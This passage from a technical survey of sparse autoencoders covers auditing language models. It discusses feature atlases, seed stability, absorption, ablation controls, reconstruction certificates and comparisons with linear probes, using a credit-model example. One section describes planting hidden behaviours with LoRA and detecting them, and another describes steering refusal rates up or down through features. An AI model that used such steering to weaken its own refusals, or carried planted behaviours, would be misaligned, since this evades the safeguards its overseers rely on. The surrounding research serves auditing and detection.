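Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, use larger models and share less of the machinery. They train a crosscoder-like dictionary on a panel of four chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and label it once. The panel's activations $h_1, \dots, h_4$ go through one encoder $E$, which produces the atlas code $z$. To attach a target model, Wu and Che train only a linear decoder $D_*$ that predicts the target's activation $h_*$ from this code:

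$$z = E(h_1, h_2, h_3, h_4), \qquad \hat{h}_* = D_* z, \qquad r_* = h_* - D_* z$$

The remainder $r_*$ is whatever the atlas fails to predict. A second, smaller SAE trained on $r_*$ forms the "residual channel", which is meant to show what the target does that the panel doesn't.

Wu and Che trained two atlases from a pool of five models. For one atlas, they included Qwen2.5 7B in the panel and held out Mistral 7B as a target, and for the other they swapped the two.

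| | FVU in the panel | FVU held out | Rise in cross-entropy in the panel | Rise in cross-entropy held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 0.35 | 0.59 | 0.08 | 0.27 |
| Qwen | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.05 | 1.04 |

Across all panel members, FVU ranged from 0.31 to 0.53. For held-out Qwen, the rise in cross-entropy means that the geometric mean probability of the correct next token fell to about 35% of its original value. Wu and Che treat this as a measurement of how much of Qwen lies outside the panel. But Qwen had an FVU of 0.53 as a panel member, so the atlas would probably miss most of the same information even with Qwen in the panel. The same comparison for Mistral suggests that more than half of what the atlas misses is ordinary reconstruction error. A feature in the residual channel is therefore not necessarily foreign to the panel. The paper also reports an FVU of 0.117 for a modified Mistral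 on neutral text, but doesn't explain why this is so much lower than 0.59.

### An active atlas feature describes the panel

The target's activation $h_*$ doesn't appear in the formula for $z$. Suppose a lender attaches its credit model to an atlas and runs an applicant's file through the system. The feature "recent missed payments" is active because the four panel models responded to the file. If the lender replaced its credit model, the same atlas features would be active at the same strengths. "Recent missed payments" would be active even if the credit model ignored the applicant's payment history.

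In the atlas channel, only the decoder $D_*$ depends on the target. If a feature's writing direction is long, which Wu and Che call strong decoder support, the feature helps predict the target's activations on general text. The direction is the same for every applicant, so it can't show what the target did with one applicant's file. Decoder support could also come from a correlation. A target that represented only "financial document" might still have some support for "missed payments", because the two usually occur together.

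Wu and Che count an active feature as evidence about the target model only if it also has decoder support, matches a difference in the target's behaviour, or changes that behaviour when an experimenter intervenes. For an individual loan decision, intervention is the most useful of these. In one intervention, adding ten Atlas features associated with refusal raised refusals of harmful requests from 28% to 58% in Mistral and from 74% to 98% in Qwen, without causing either model to refuse any of 100 harmless requests.

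### What the residual channel found

Wu and Che tested the residual channel by planting behaviours that the panel lacked. They used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small add-on to the weights, to make Mistral and Qwen promote a fictional dessert brand, defend Ptolemy's epicycles or advocate the Flying Spaghetti Monster. For each modified model, they fitted a new decoder on neutral text and trained a residual SAE on the model's answers to relevant and unrelated prompts. They then ranked the SAE's features by how much more active they were for relevant prompts than for unrelated ones.

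In the residual channel, a feature for the planted behaviour ranked first in every reported run. On Mistral, the best such feature had an average rank of 12 in a native SAE and 9 in a crosscoder. However, the comparison favours the residual channel because its SAE was trained on the answers that contained the planted behaviour, while the native SAE and the crosscoder were trained on 400 million tokens. Training a native SAE on the same answers would show how much of the advantage comes from removing the atlas's prediction. The test also assumes that the auditor already knows which prompts bring out the behaviour.

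Suppressing a combination of the top six features stopped the planted behaviour entirely. The behaviour did not appear on unrelated prompts before or after suppression, so those prompts provide little evidence about side effects. Wu and Che note that the intervention can make answers generic, and they recommend it only for diagnosis.

They also looked for a behaviour in Qwen that nobody had planted. They compared 96 political texts with 96 neutral ones and found residual features for emergency powers, suspending media during unrest, and law-and-order arguments that gave less weight to individual rights. Suppressing these features lowered Qwen's refusal rate on one set of political prompts from 100% to 64%, and the share of law-and-order framing on another set from 100% to 42%. Answers about mathematics, code, recipes and weather were essentially unaffected. This is good evidence that the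 features influence how Qwen handles those prompts, but weaker evidence that the behaviour is specific to Qwen, because the result depends on the four models in the panel and the answers were scored by a program rather than human readers.

A lender could use the same approach to look for something that its credit model does and other models don't, such as treating a postcode as a sign of risk. The lender would have to write and test new labels for whatever it found, because the atlas's labels don't cover the residual channel. If the panel models treated postcodes the same way, the pattern would probably become part of the atlas and wouldn't show up in the residual channel.

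## Would a second dictionary trained on the same model find the same features?

A second dictionary would find only some of the same features. In the main experiments below, two SAEs trained on the same model and text, but from different random starting weights, shared between 30% and about 75% of their features.

This affects how to read any comparison between models. Suppose 40% of the features in one model's SAE have a match in another model's SAE. If a second SAE trained on the first model matches only 42% of the first SAE's features, the 40% is little evidence that the models differ. Without that control, nobody can tell whether a mismatch comes from the models or from the SAEs. For example, the native SAEs of Ognev and colleagues agreed less well across models than their shared dictionary did, but some of that gap may arise because separately trained SAEs divide up similar information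 in different ways.

Running a base model's SAE on a fine-tuned model, or moving an SAE between models with a stitch, avoids the mismatch between separately trained dictionaries because there is only one dictionary. But that dictionary keeps any quirks that arose by chance in its original training run.

### Training again from a different seed

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on one MLP of Pythia 160M. Both SAEs processed the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and differed only in their random seed, the number that determines an SAE's starting weights. Paulo and Belrose then used an algorithm to pair the features one to one, maximizing average cosine similarity, once for the detecting directions and once for the writing directions. They counted a feature as shared if it had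 the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time. The SAEs shared 42% of their features. For SAEs with about 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

The share of unmatched features fell only slowly as more seeds were added. With nine SAEs, about 35% of the features in any one of them had no match in the other eight. Features that recurred in more SAEs had better labels on average, but some unmatched features also had good ones. One was active on abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations and had a detection score of 0.865, although the feature it was paired with in the other SAE was almost unrelated (a similarity of 0.10). A good label score therefore doesn't show that another training run would find the feature.

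Comparing published SAEs can understate how much their features depend on the random seed. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in Gemma Scope started from the same seed. Agreement between two of them is therefore weaker evidence that another training run would find the same features than agreement between SAEs with independent seeds.

The experiments in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* used 96 TopK SAEs, each with 16,384 features, trained on one layer of GPT-2. For each feature $i$ in one SAE, the researchers estimated the chance that it would reappear in another:

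$$\hat p_i = \frac{\text{number of other SAEs with a match for feature } i}{95}$$

Two features counted as a match if their writing directions had a similarity of at least 0.7. About 52% of features were stable ($\hat p_i \ge 0.95$), about 10% were unstable ($\hat p_i \le 0.05$), and the average $\hat p_i$ was about 0.75. This result is more encouraging than Paulo and Belrose's, but it comes from a smaller dictionary trained on a different part of a different model. The matching also ignored detecting directions.

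The design of the SAE also made a large difference:

| Design | Active features per token | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a sparsity penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU (a learned cut-off per feature) | 58 | 0.884 | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 49.9% | 11.8% |

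Allowing more active features improved the TopK reconstructions but made the features less reproducible, so an auditor who picks the SAE with the lowest FVU may get less stable features. Longer training helped at first, but about 8% of features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

Unstable features mattered less to the model's predictions. They were active less than half as often as stable ones, so the researchers removed four times as many of them to compensate. Removing them still damaged the reconstruction and next-token predictions much less than removing stable features did. Unstable features were also more often labeled as being about spelling, and 39% of their labels contained the word "substring", compared with 11% for stable features. A "recent missed payments" feature could be stable or unstable, since it concerns meaning, like many stable features, but is probably rare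 in web text, like many unstable ones.

### Splitting and absorption in a loan file

Dictionaries can disagree because of their size as well as their seeds, since size changes what counts as one feature. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call a set of features canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, where atomic means that no feature is a combination of simpler ones. They tested for completeness and atomicity by comparing SAEs of different sizes.

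Researchers tested whether a small GPT-2 SAE was complete by inserting features from a larger one. Some of these features improved the reconstruction, so they must have carried information that the smaller SAE lacked. For example, an SAE with 1,536 features had one for "make sure", but the closest feature in an SAE with 768 features had a similarity to it of only about 0.3.

To test whether features are atomic, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on the writing directions of an SAE with 49,152 features. It rebuilt each direction from about four of its 2,304 entries. The direction for Albert Einstein broke down into entries for science, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. GPT-4o-mini picked the feature that a breakdown described from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The meta-SAE explained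 only 55% of the variance, so the breakdowns are partial. The study covered just two models and no very large SAEs.

Suppose a loan file contains the line "mortgage payment missed in March". Depending on the dictionary, the same line could activate any of these sets of features:

| Dictionary | Active features |
|---|---|
| Small | "missed payments", "recent events" |
| Larger, with splitting | "missed mortgage payments", "recent events" |
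| Larger, with composition | "recent missed payments" |
| Larger, with absorption | "missed mortgage payments", "recent events", but not the general "missed payments" feature, which is also in the dictionary |

In feature splitting, a broad feature in a small dictionary becomes several narrower ones in a larger dictionary. Composition merges two features into one. Leask and colleagues attribute composition to the pressure for sparsity, since a representation with one active feature is sparser than one with two. The lender's "recent missed payments" feature may result from this pressure rather than being a unit the credit model uses.

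Absorption is the most dangerous of the three for an audit. Paulo and Belrose give the standard example, in which a feature for words beginning with L is inactive on "lion" because the dictionary also has a feature for that word. In the loan file, the general feature would be inactive on mortgages because the narrower one would be active instead. The general feature's top examples would all mention missed payments, so its label would look right, but an auditor who checked only this feature would conclude that the model had not represented the missed payment. More training data may not fix this. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, found that SAEs trained on less data often had less absorption than those trained on 500 million tokens.

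### How much data the features need

Ghosh and colleagues trained four kinds of SAE on activations from three language models, using 5 million to 500 million tokens. With 5 million tokens, the reconstructions already preserved the models' predictions nearly as well as with 500 million, but the features still changed a lot with more training. For one design on Gemma 2 2B, only 2% of the features learned after 5 million tokens had a strict match in the 500-million-token SAE, compared with 29% after 50 million.

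More data didn't consistently raise the scores for automatic labels either. A lender that trained a native SAE on 5,000 loan files of 1,000 tokens each could therefore get a low FVU and plausible labels, even though a longer run would replace most of the features.

Even with unlimited data, two dictionaries might not find the same features. Ghosh and colleagues prove that the features converge if, among other conditions, training approaches the best possible solution and every best solution contains the same features. Both are strong conditions, and the seed experiments suggest that at least one of them fails in practice.

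### Predicting stability from a single run

Training dozens of SAEs to find the stable features takes a lot of compute. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for a predictor of stability that needs less. They trained TopK SAEs on Pythia 70M with three random seeds and tried to predict which features had a match in both other SAEs and which had a match in neither.

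The best single predictor was neighbour crowding, the average similarity between a feature's writing direction and its ten nearest neighbours in the same SAE. It had an AUC of 0.816, where 0.5 is chance, versus 0.610 for how often a feature was active. A classifier that combined six such statistics reached 0.869.

Lim and colleagues had expected crowded features to be less stable, because a crowded region seems to offer more ways to place the directions. Mistaken matches probably don't explain the unexpected result, even though a crowded feature could easily pass the 0.7 threshold by matching the wrong neighbour. Matched features were also active on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, while the second-best matches had a correlation of 0.03 or less.

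The classifier also worked on other models. The table compares it with classifiers trained on each model's own stability data. All comparisons use SAEs trained on 500 million tokens.

| Applied to | AUC of the Pythia 70M classifier | AUC of the model's own classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 0.839 | 0.842 |
| Pythia 410M | 0.819 | 0.831 |
| GPT-2 small | 0.772 | 0.823 |

These figures depend on rescaling the six statistics to each new model. Without rescaling, the AUC fell to 0.414 on GPT-2, worse than guessing, because one statistic varied 142 times as much on GPT-2 as on Pythia 70M.

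A lender could use this method to decide which features to distrust before paying experts to check them, but the method would still misrank many pairs. The study excluded features that were active fewer than 100 times in 1.31 million tokens. It also showed only that the predictor carries over between models, not that stable features do.

### Groups of features may be more reproducible

When a feature fails to reappear, the new SAE may still contain the same information in another form. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* supports this. Each SAE's unstable features were concentrated in a limited region of the activation space, and the main directions of that region in one SAE also accurately described the unstable features of the others.

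An artificial test showed how SAEs trained from different seeds can learn different features. It used 32-dimensional activations built from 100 known directions, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly. Features for the 20 in the plane reappeared across seeds only about a quarter of the time, because many different sets of directions can describe the same plane.

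The lender can't cite this region yet, because in GPT-2 it was equivalent to about 60% of the available dimensions, or more than 450 of 768, which is much too broad to label. A more practical method was to pool the features of several SAEs, remove duplicates and start a new SAE from those that recurred most often. After brief further training, the new SAE was more stable than an ordinary one and explained almost as much variance.

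Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, tested whether connections between features are reproducible. An attribution graph records how strongly each feature at one layer affects each feature at the next. In matrix form,

$$W = EJD$$

where $D$ holds the writing directions of the earlier SAE, $J$ describes how the model turns a small change in the earlier activation into a change in the later one, and $E$ holds the detecting directions of the later SAE. Li trained pairs of SAEs on two neighbouring layers of Pythia 70M from six seeds. He then rebuilt the graph from one seed, $A$, using the features of another, and scored the result $\hat A$ by the share of the squared norm it recovered:

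$$s = 1 - \frac{\sum \|A - \hat A\|^2}{\sum \|A\|^2}$$

On the whole graph, pairing features one to one scored 0.22, while expressing each feature as a combination of a few features from the other seed scored 0.57. Only about 20% of writing directions needed just one partner, so most of what the two SAEs shared was visible only when features were compared in groups.

Auditors usually look at a smaller graph of only the features active on a particular text. For the first seed's active features, combinations of any of the second seed's features scored 0.85, but combinations of only its active features scored 0.47. Most of the loss came from features that had narrowly missed the TopK cut-off. Adding back the 10% of inactive features closest to the cut-off recovered 73% of the loss, while adding back a random 10% recovered 11%. Two auditors with different SAEs could therefore draw quite different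 graphs for the same loan file even if the underlying connections were similar.

### SAEs with random parts

A reproducible feature could still describe the model poorly, so researchers also need to know what score an SAE would get without learning meaningful directions. Korznikov and colleagues tested this on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B by fixing parts of the SAE at random values. One version had random writing directions, and another had random detecting directions. In a third, "soft-frozen" version, each writing direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

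The table shows one design on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. Probing measures how well the best single feature identifies a concept such as a person's profession, where guessing would score 0.5. Causal editing measures whether changing features can alter one fact about a subject without altering the others.

| | Fully trained | Soft-frozen | Random writing | Random detecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
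| Explained variance | 0.852 | 0.785 | 0.570 | 0.475 |
| Probing | 0.721 | 0.659 | 0.692 | 0.638 |
| Causal editing | 0.720 | 0.728 | 0.554 | 0.641 |

Labels for the soft-frozen SAE's features predicted when those features were active with about 88% accuracy, compared with 90% for the fully trained SAE. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the standard tests are not enough to show that an SAE has learned meaningful features.

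That conclusion is sound, but the paper's claim that the random versions "match" trained SAEs is too strong. No single random version came close to the trained SAEs on every test. Trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 statistical comparisons for explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for causal editing.

The soft-frozen version is also less random than it sounds. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of up to 0.6 with a meaningful direction at right angles to that starting point, because $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$. The detecting directions, which determine when features are active, were trained without constraint, so good labels aren't surprising. In a harsher test with random detecting directions, only about 30% of features had label scores above 0.7.

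Korznikov and colleagues also consider the objection that SAEs represent concepts in groups of features. When they used the five best features for each concept, the random versions were only 3–8% behind. But five features chosen for one concept are a much smaller group than the regions in the seed experiments, so this result doesn't settle whether the objection is right.

No formal reply to the paper appears to have been published, but testing whether features are reproducible partly answers it. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* repeated its experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing from text. SAEs trained on it could still get high label scores, as Heap and colleagues had found for other untrained models, but the share of features that were stable across retraining fell sharply. Retraining the SAE can therefore reveal a failure that label scores don't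 detect.

### Citing a single feature as a reason

Suppose one SAE attributes a refusal to "recent missed payments" and a second SAE of the same credit model attributes it to "missed mortgage payments" and "recent events". Both could be correct, because they may describe the same information at different levels of detail. But the lender's choice of SAE would determine which reason the applicant received. A feature found by only one SAE may still have influenced the decision, and only a causal test on the credit model can establish whether it did.

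The lender can check whether a feature recurs by training three more SAEs from new seeds, which would take about 36 GPU-hours for a model with 2 billion parameters at the speed Korznikov and colleagues report. A feature with a 95% chance of reappearing in each new SAE would turn up in all three about 86% of the time, while one with a 5% chance would turn up in at least one only about 14% of the time. If the feature is missing from a new SAE, the lender should check whether a few of that SAE's features together cover the same files.

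An audit should also check how close the feature was to the cut-off for being active. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often features in GPT-2 SAEs stayed active after a paraphrase. For fairly rare features, the rate fell from 64.5% to 49.7% as the number of features allowed to be active at once rose from 32 to 128, while common features remained much more reliable. Active features closest to the cut-off disappeared in 94% of cases, compared with 0.6% for those furthest above it. If "recent missed payments" only just made the cut-off, a small change in the applicant's wording could remove it from the explanation even if the credit model would still refuse the loan.

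## How can one tell whether a feature drove the decision?

An applicant's file can activate the "recent missed payments" feature even if the credit model doesn't use missed payments in its recommendation. To cite the feature as a reason for the refusal, the lender has to show that the recommendation depended on it, which requires an experiment on the credit model.

A feature can predict refusals without driving them. Suppose the model refuses 80% of the files that activate the feature and 30% of the rest. This could happen even if the model's decisions depended only on total debt, because people with large debts may also miss more payments. Conversely, a feature that is equally active on every file can't predict which ones the model refuses, yet removing it might change many recommendations.

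*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) reviews 138 studies and grades the evidence separately for each kind of claim. For claims about a feature's role inside the model, the review rates evidence as weak if it shows only that features are active together, and as moderate if an intervention has the predicted effect. Stronger evidence also requires changing the meaning of the input, controlling for reconstruction error, and testing other routes through the model.

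### Removing one feature from a refusal

A convenient measure of the recommendation is the log-odds of refusal, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the probability of refusal. It is positive when refusal is more likely than approval and negative when approval is more likely. The figures below are invented.

| Activation passed to the later layers | Log-odds of refusal | Probability of refusal |
|---|---|---|
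| Original | 0.8 | 69% |
| SAE reconstruction | 0.1 | 52% |
| SAE reconstruction without "recent missed payments" | −0.2 | 45% |

Replacing the activation with its reconstruction lowered the score by 0.7, and removing the feature then lowered it by another 0.3. A lender that compared only the first and last rows would attribute the full drop of 1.0, and the change from refusal to approval, to removing the feature.

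The 0.7 is the effect of the remainder, the part of the activation that the SAE failed to rebuild. The remainder may contain a reason that the dictionary lacks, such as the applicant's postcode, or losing it may have disturbed the later layers. The experiment can't separate these possibilities. A borrowed SAE will often leave a larger remainder, as in the Gemma stitching experiment, where the FVU was 0.42 on the target.

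The lender can avoid mixing the two effects by adding the remainder back. If $z$ is the list of feature activities, $z'$ is the edited list and $e = x - \hat{x}$ is the remainder, the edited activation is

$$x' = \hat{x}' + e = x + W_{\text{dec}}(z' - z)$$

This formula ablates feature $i$ by subtracting its activity times its writing direction from the original activation, leaving everything else unchanged. If the effects in the table add up, the score would fall from 0.8 to 0.5, which is still a 62% chance of refusal. Missed payments would then have contributed to the refusal, but the model would have refused without them. The later layers aren't linear, so the lender should run the model with the feature ablated this way rather than rely on the estimate from the table.

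### Controls for an ablation

Lamsiyah and colleagues list several controls that rule out different mistakes. The simplest is a null edit, which runs the whole procedure without changing any feature. If the remainder is restored, the score should stay at 0.8. Any other result points to an error in the code.

A large enough change to the activation can move the output whatever the direction of the change, so the lender should also subtract vectors of the same length in random directions. If only 2 of 200 random vectors lower the score by 0.3 or more, the size of the edit probably doesn't explain the effect. This test is fairly easy to pass, since the later layers may make little use of a random direction. A harder test is to subtract vectors of the same length along the writing directions of other features active in the file.

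Setting a feature to zero can also create an activation that the model would never produce on a real file. Restoring the remainder doesn't prevent this. The lender can instead set the feature to the value it has on a similar file without missed payments.

Testing the edit on unrelated prompts can reveal side effects. Ordinary ablation does nothing where the feature is already inactive, so this test has to subtract the same fixed vector from the model's activations on every prompt. If the model also refuses fewer loan applications that don't mention missed payments, the edit may have weakened refusal in general.

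Even a well-controlled effect doesn't show that the SAE found the units the model uses. For example, the soft-frozen SAE of Korznikov and colleagues did as well on causal editing as the fully trained one.

### Steering and attribution

If steering with "recent missed payments" makes the model refuse a file that it would otherwise approve, the feature can cause refusals. That doesn't show that it caused this applicant's refusal, because the feature may have been much weaker in her file. The lender should steer at strengths that occur in real files and compare the result with the effect of adding random vectors of the same size.

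Attribution estimates the effect of removing each feature without running a separate ablation. A single backward pass through the model gives the gradient $g$, which records how much the refusal score would change for a small change in each number of the activation. For a feature with activity $z_i$ and writing direction $d_i$, the estimated contribution is

$$z_i\,(d_i \cdot g)$$

If the activity is 2 and $d_i \cdot g$ is 0.2, attribution predicts that removing the feature will lower the score by 0.4. The actual fall might be 0.3, because the estimate assumes that the score changes linearly. A long loan file can have thousands of tokens with dozens of active features each, so attribution is useful for choosing which features to ablate. Lamsiyah and colleagues likewise recommend attribution between features as a way to find candidates for a causal test.

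Ablation and attribution can both miss a feature's influence when another feature is enough to produce the same effect. Suppose the later layers add 1 to the refusal score if a file contains missed payments, high debt, or both. In a file with both, removing either feature alone leaves the score unchanged, and each has an attribution of zero. Removing both lowers the score by 1. The lender should therefore also ablate related features together, including narrower versions such as "missed mortgage payments".

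An intervention can also succeed through a route that the model doesn't normally use. Makelov and colleagues (2024) constructed such a case for patching, in which an experimenter copies part of one text's activation into another's. In a simplified version, the activation has just two numbers. The first records missed payments, but the later layers don't use it. The second is zero on every real file, though the later layers would add any nonzero value to the refusal score.

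A file with missed payments has the activation $(2, 0)$, and a file without them has $(0, 0)$. Suppose the experimenter copies only the part of the first activation that lies along the direction $(1, 1)$ into the second file. That part is $(1, 1)$, so the second file's activation becomes $(1, 1)$ and its refusal score rises by 1. The experiment appears to show that missed payments cause refusals, although in real files they never affect the score.

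Deleting the missed payments from the first file would expose the mistake, because the file's score wouldn't change. The same kind of test works on a closed model that returns a score or recommendation. It can show that the refusal depends on the missed payments, but not that they affect it through any particular feature. Tests of the feature itself must run on the decision model, especially since SharedSAE features with similar activity often had different effects in different models.

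### A certificate for the whole reconstruction

The large remainder in the invented refusal raises the question of how much of a model's behaviour an SAE must preserve before anyone should rely on it. *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal, 2026) proposes a mathematical certificate, an upper limit on the model's average prediction loss calculated through the SAE.

They first run calibration text through the model and collect every feature that is ever among the $k$ most active. These features form the pool $G$. They then build a proxy model, which is the original model with its activation at one layer replaced by a reconstruction that uses only features from the pool. On $N$ new texts, they measure three things:

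- $\hat{R}(h_G)$, the proxy's average loss in bits per token.
- $\hat\epsilon$, the average absolute difference between the original model's loss and its loss with the full SAE in place.
- $\hat\eta$, the share of texts that need a feature outside the pool.

A single token could make the loss arbitrarily large if the model had given it almost no probability. The method therefore mixes each prediction with a uniform guess over all $V$ tokens in the vocabulary, giving the guess a weight of $\alpha$. This smoothing keeps every loss within a range of width

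$$\Delta = \log_2\left(1 + \frac{(1-\alpha)V}{\alpha}\right)$$

If the three quantities were known exactly, the original model's average loss $R(M)$ could be at most $R(h_G) + \epsilon + \Delta\eta$. The gap $\epsilon$ covers the change from the model to its SAE reconstruction, and each text that needs a missing feature can add at most $\Delta$. Because the quantities come from a sample, the theorem adds a margin for each. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

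$$R(M) \le \hat{R}(h_G) + \hat\epsilon + \Delta\,(\hat\eta + 2m_3 + m_6), \qquad \text{where } m_c = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(c/\delta)}{2N}}$$

The margin $m_3$ counts twice, once for the proxy's loss and once for $\hat\eta$, and $m_6$ is the margin for the gap.

For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and smoothing of 0.1, $\Delta$ is $\log_2(450{,}001)$, or about 18.78 bits. With 100,000 texts and $\delta = 0.05$, $2\Delta m_3$ is about 0.17 bits and $\Delta m_6$ is about 0.09. Sampling therefore adds only about 0.26 bits, and the rest of the bound comes from the three measurements.

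Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal call a certificate non-vacuous if it is lower than the loss of a uniform guess over the vocabulary, which is about 15.6 bits for 50,000 tokens. This is a very low standard. In their results for Llama 3 8B with smoothing of 0.5, the original model had a loss of 5.29 bits, while a uniform guess would have a loss of 16.97 bits.

| Layer | Proxy loss | Gap $\hat\epsilon$ | Lowest possible certificate | Same most likely next token |
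|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 10.72 | 5.45 | 17.05 | 18% |
| 20 | 8.73 | 3.45 | 12.52 | 36% |
| 30 | 6.21 | 0.92 | 7.17 | 67% |

The fourth column gives the certificate with the sampling terms set to zero, and the last column compares the original model with the same model after full SAE reconstruction. At layer 20, the SAE's certificate can be non-vacuous even though the original and reconstructed models agree on the most likely next token only 36% of the time. In GPT-2 small, the certificate varied much less between layers.

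The certificate also applies only to text like the sample. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal tested 32-token passages from ordinary web pages. The certificate did not become vacuous when they replaced 15% of the tokens at random, but it did on completely random text. A lender would therefore need a large random sample of its own loan files.

Even then, the certificate would limit only the average prediction loss. It doesn't certify a label or a single decision, and Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal explicitly exclude claims about the meaning or causal role of individual features. Swapping the labels "recent missed payments" and "formal apology" would leave every term in the theorem unchanged. An SAE with a good certificate could also leave 0.7 of one applicant's refusal score unexplained.

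### Features that match but never fire

Several of the retraining and transfer studies count a feature as recovered if another dictionary has one with a similar writing direction. This comparison leaves out the detecting direction and the sparsity rule, so a feature can match almost perfectly and still never respond to its supposed concept.

Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, demonstrated this in toy models whose true features were known. One tiny network represented 22 artificial features well in 8 dimensions. Bal trained SAEs with 128 features on its activations and matched each true feature to the SAE feature with the most similar writing direction, ignoring the sign. In the better SAE, all 22 matches had a similarity of at least 0.9. Yet two of the matched SAE features, with similarities of 0.9997 and 0.9998, were never active in 500 samples containing the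 true feature. Bal calls such matches causally inert, because ablating a feature that is already at zero has no effect.

This happened because the network had stored some concepts in opposite directions. In the dictionary from the first section, feature B had the direction $(0, 1)$. A concept stored as $(0, -1)$ matches B perfectly if we ignore the sign, but it gives B a negative score, which the encoders in Bal's SAEs set to zero. If a credit model stored "missed payments" and "payments up to date" as opposites, one SAE feature could match both but respond to only one.

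When Bal forced the two inert features to negative values, the concepts they had failed to detect became much stronger in the output. Steering therefore didn't reveal this failure, because a feature can steer the model towards a concept without ever detecting it.

Bal also tested a deliberately degraded SAE, in which 17 of all 22 matches (77%) were inert. The paper identifies only one of those 17 as having passed the 0.9 threshold, although its abstract states that up to 77% of the features that passed were inert. In a second run, 3 of the 18 matches that passed were inert.

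There is little evidence on how common this is in real language models. In a small test on a published SAE for GPT-2 small, only 7 of 83 concepts had a match above a lower threshold of 0.5, and one of those seven was inert. Ablating the typical matched feature changed the scores of words for its own concept only about 1.6 times as much as the scores of words for other concepts. For the better toy SAE, that ratio was 134. A lender can easily check its own feature by running files that mention missed payments through the decision model and counting how many activate the feature.

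### SAEs against simple probes

A lender may not need an SAE if it only wants to know whether the model's activations contain information about missed payments. It could label some files and train a linear probe, a classifier that takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared classifiers built on SAE features with standard classifiers built directly on the activations of Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. The comparison covered 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines. The researchers expected SAEs to help most under difficult conditions, so they tried small training sets, unbalanced classes, incorrect labels and test texts that differed from the training texts. The SAE classifiers had no consistent advantage under any of these conditions.

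Some apparent gains from SAE features came from comparing them with weak baselines. Classifiers that used SAE features from only the last token beat the standard methods on 2.2% of the datasets. When Kantamneni and colleagues gave the SAE classifiers each feature's highest activation anywhere in the text, the SAE classifiers won 19.6% of the time on a subset of 60 datasets. But their win rate fell to 8.7% once the standard classifiers could also combine information from several tokens. This comparison matters for loan files, where the relevant facts may be far from the last token.

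One failure resembles Karne's results for Serbian. A single SAE feature identified English texts containing "living room" with an AUC of 0.99, but its AUC fell to 0.64 when the texts were translated into French. The feature wasn't active on the French phrase.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reached a similar conclusion in 2025. They trained classifiers to recognise harmful requests, then tested them on requests from new sources with new jailbreaks (wording designed to get round a model's safeguards). A linear probe had an AUC above 0.999 on these unfamiliar requests. Classifiers using five or more SAE features were nearly perfect on familiar data but did less well than the probe on the new requests. Probes trained on the SAE's reconstruction also did worse than probes trained on the original activations, so the SAE had lost some relevant information.

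SAEs helped the team find a flaw in its data. The researchers noticed that only the harmless training set contained questions, because a feature for question marks separated the two training sets well. They cleaned the data before the comparison, which probably helped the linear probes too. The team nevertheless gave fundamental SAE research a lower priority for the time being.

These comparisons measure detection, so they don't settle whether SAE features help explain decisions. Even a probe that detects missed payments perfectly doesn't show that the model uses that information. The lender can test this by removing the probe's direction from the activation, but the test needs the same controls as for an SAE feature.

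### What later work has answered

Discussing the DeepMind results, the interpretability researcher Sam Marks objected that even a perfect SAE might not produce classifiers that work better on unfamiliar data. He thought the experiments tested whether classifiers generalise better when they rely on a few sensible concepts, not whether SAEs find the right concepts. Neel Nanda, one of the DeepMind researchers, replied that a large gap between SAEs and probes still counts against SAEs, and that he had also changed his view because of other failures, such as missing features and low sensitivity.

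Smith and colleagues left open whether their SAE missed the concept of harmful intent or the model had no single concept for it. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) avoids this uncertainty by using artificial activations with known features. Linear probes averaged an F1 score of 0.974 on these activations, compared with about 0.88 for the best SAE design. The probes covered only the 4,096 most frequent features, but those features were built into the activations, so at least part of the gap comes from the SAEs. The result doesn't answer Marks's objection about unfamiliar data.

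Newer designs haven't closed the gap on real models either. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) describes a design that beat existing SAEs on SAEBench's classification tasks but was only slightly better on the 113 datasets from Kantamneni and colleagues.

Simple directions have also done better than SAE-based ones at steering. Lamsiyah and colleagues review a 2026 benchmark that tested methods for making the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B answer in a chosen language. Directions calculated from average activations scored 84.5, while a version based on SAE features scored 42.3. The two methods used different layers, so the SAE may not explain the whole difference.

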